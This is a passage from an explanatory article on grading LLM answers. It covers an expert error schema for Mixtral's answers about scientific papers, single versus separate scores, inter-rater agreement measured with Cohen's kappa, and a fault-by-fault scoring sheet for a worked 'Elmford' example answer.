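Trained specialists also need help to see some faults. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) developed a classification from a model's answers to 68 questions about scientific papers. Two of the papers' own authors wrote the questions and assessed the answers. The classification has 20 error patterns in seven categories: incorrect answers, hallucinations, incomplete answers, misread questions, poor synthesis, formatting issues and system failures.

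The team then tested the classification with ten more scientists, who asked the model about their own papers. They first criticised the answers freely, then used a list of questions based on the classification. Without the list, only one scientist mentioned made-up citation details, after noticing errors in their own name. With the list, eight did according to the study's table, although its text names only five. The model, Mixtral 8x7B, was small and is now old, so the kinds of error are more useful than their frequency.

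Martin-Boyle and colleagues let an answer have several labels, so they can count one error twice. For example, they list an answer that used the symbol *pₓ* where the paper had a different one as both an incorrect answer and a formatting issue. Their formatting category covers wordiness, notation, language and inconsistent references, so quotation marks around a paraphrase don't clearly belong in it.

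The experts originally used "misleading" as a label too, but the team dropped it because many kinds of error can mislead, so it describes a consequence of errors rather than an error. That is a good reason to record the quotation marks as the fault in claim 5 instead of labelling the claim "misleading". But a classification built this way needs categories for faults of form, or true claims in a misleading form will be marked as having no fault.

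### One score or several

A developer choosing between two models may want a single number, and the simplest would be the average of factual precision, citation recall and citation precision. For the Elmford answer, this is 57%. Changing the repair bill to £14 million raises the average to 72%. The correction improves all three scores because the claim becomes true and its link now supports it, so the average counts this one error three times. Deleting the two irrelevant links on claim 1 raises the average from 57% to 61%. Removing the quotation marks from claim 5 leaves the average at 57% if the evaluator reads the claim for its meaning, because none of the three scores then counts them.

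Weights could correct this, but someone has to choose them. An answer that gets the bill right but has five more irrelevant links is better than the original only if a wrong bill counts for more than five bad links. A taxpayer would probably think it does. A reporter about to copy the engineer's sentence might care more about the quotation than about the bill or the links. Kalai and colleagues' penalty for wrong answers is one such weight. A profile, which reports each score separately, lets readers apply their own weights. It would also have shown at once why Oumi's two versions of Gemini swapped places.

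Separate scores are only useful if different raters would give similar ones. In Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study, the experts and the model's developer produced 49 labels between them, but only 20 overlapped. Some of the ten scientists wanted full technical detail, which others criticised as wordy, and some valued an admission of uncertainty that others found frustrating. Clearer instructions can reduce such differences, but a list of questions long enough to cover everything tires raters, as the study's 34 questions did.

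Simple agreement can also make a rare fault look easier to judge than it is. If two raters each flagged 6% of answers at random, they would agree on 89% of answers, mostly by both leaving an answer unflagged. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Raters who agreed on 90% of those answers would have a kappa of only about 0.11, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A profile should give a separate kappa for each score, since raters may agree well on broken links but hardly at all on tone.

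### A scoring sheet for the Elmford answer

An evaluator can record each fault just once by asking which edit would remove it and entering it under whatever that edit changes. Correcting the bill also fixes the link on claim 4, so the evaluator records a factual error there and no citation error. Rewording claim 6 as something the council hopes for also fixes its link. Five of the eight links are citation errors when judged one by one, but only three need to be replaced or deleted. The sheet has no row for "ungrounded" because the term describes the result of faults already recorded.

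The last column assumes an evaluator who reads claim 5 for its meaning and accepts the forecast in claim 6.

| Claim | Fault | Recorded as | Edit that removes it | Scores that improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two links lead to irrelevant pages | Two citation errors | Delete both links | Citation precision |
| 2 | None | – | – | – |
| 3 | The linked page does not mention cracks | One citation error | Link to a page that does | Citation recall and precision |
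| 4 | The repair bill is £10 million too low | One factual error | Write "£14 million" | Factual precision, citation recall and precision |
| 5 | Quotation marks enclose a paraphrase | One case of misleading formatting | Remove the marks or use her exact words | Quotation accuracy |
| 6 | A hope appears as a schedule | One framing error | Write "the council hopes to reopen it in 2027" | Citation recall and precision |
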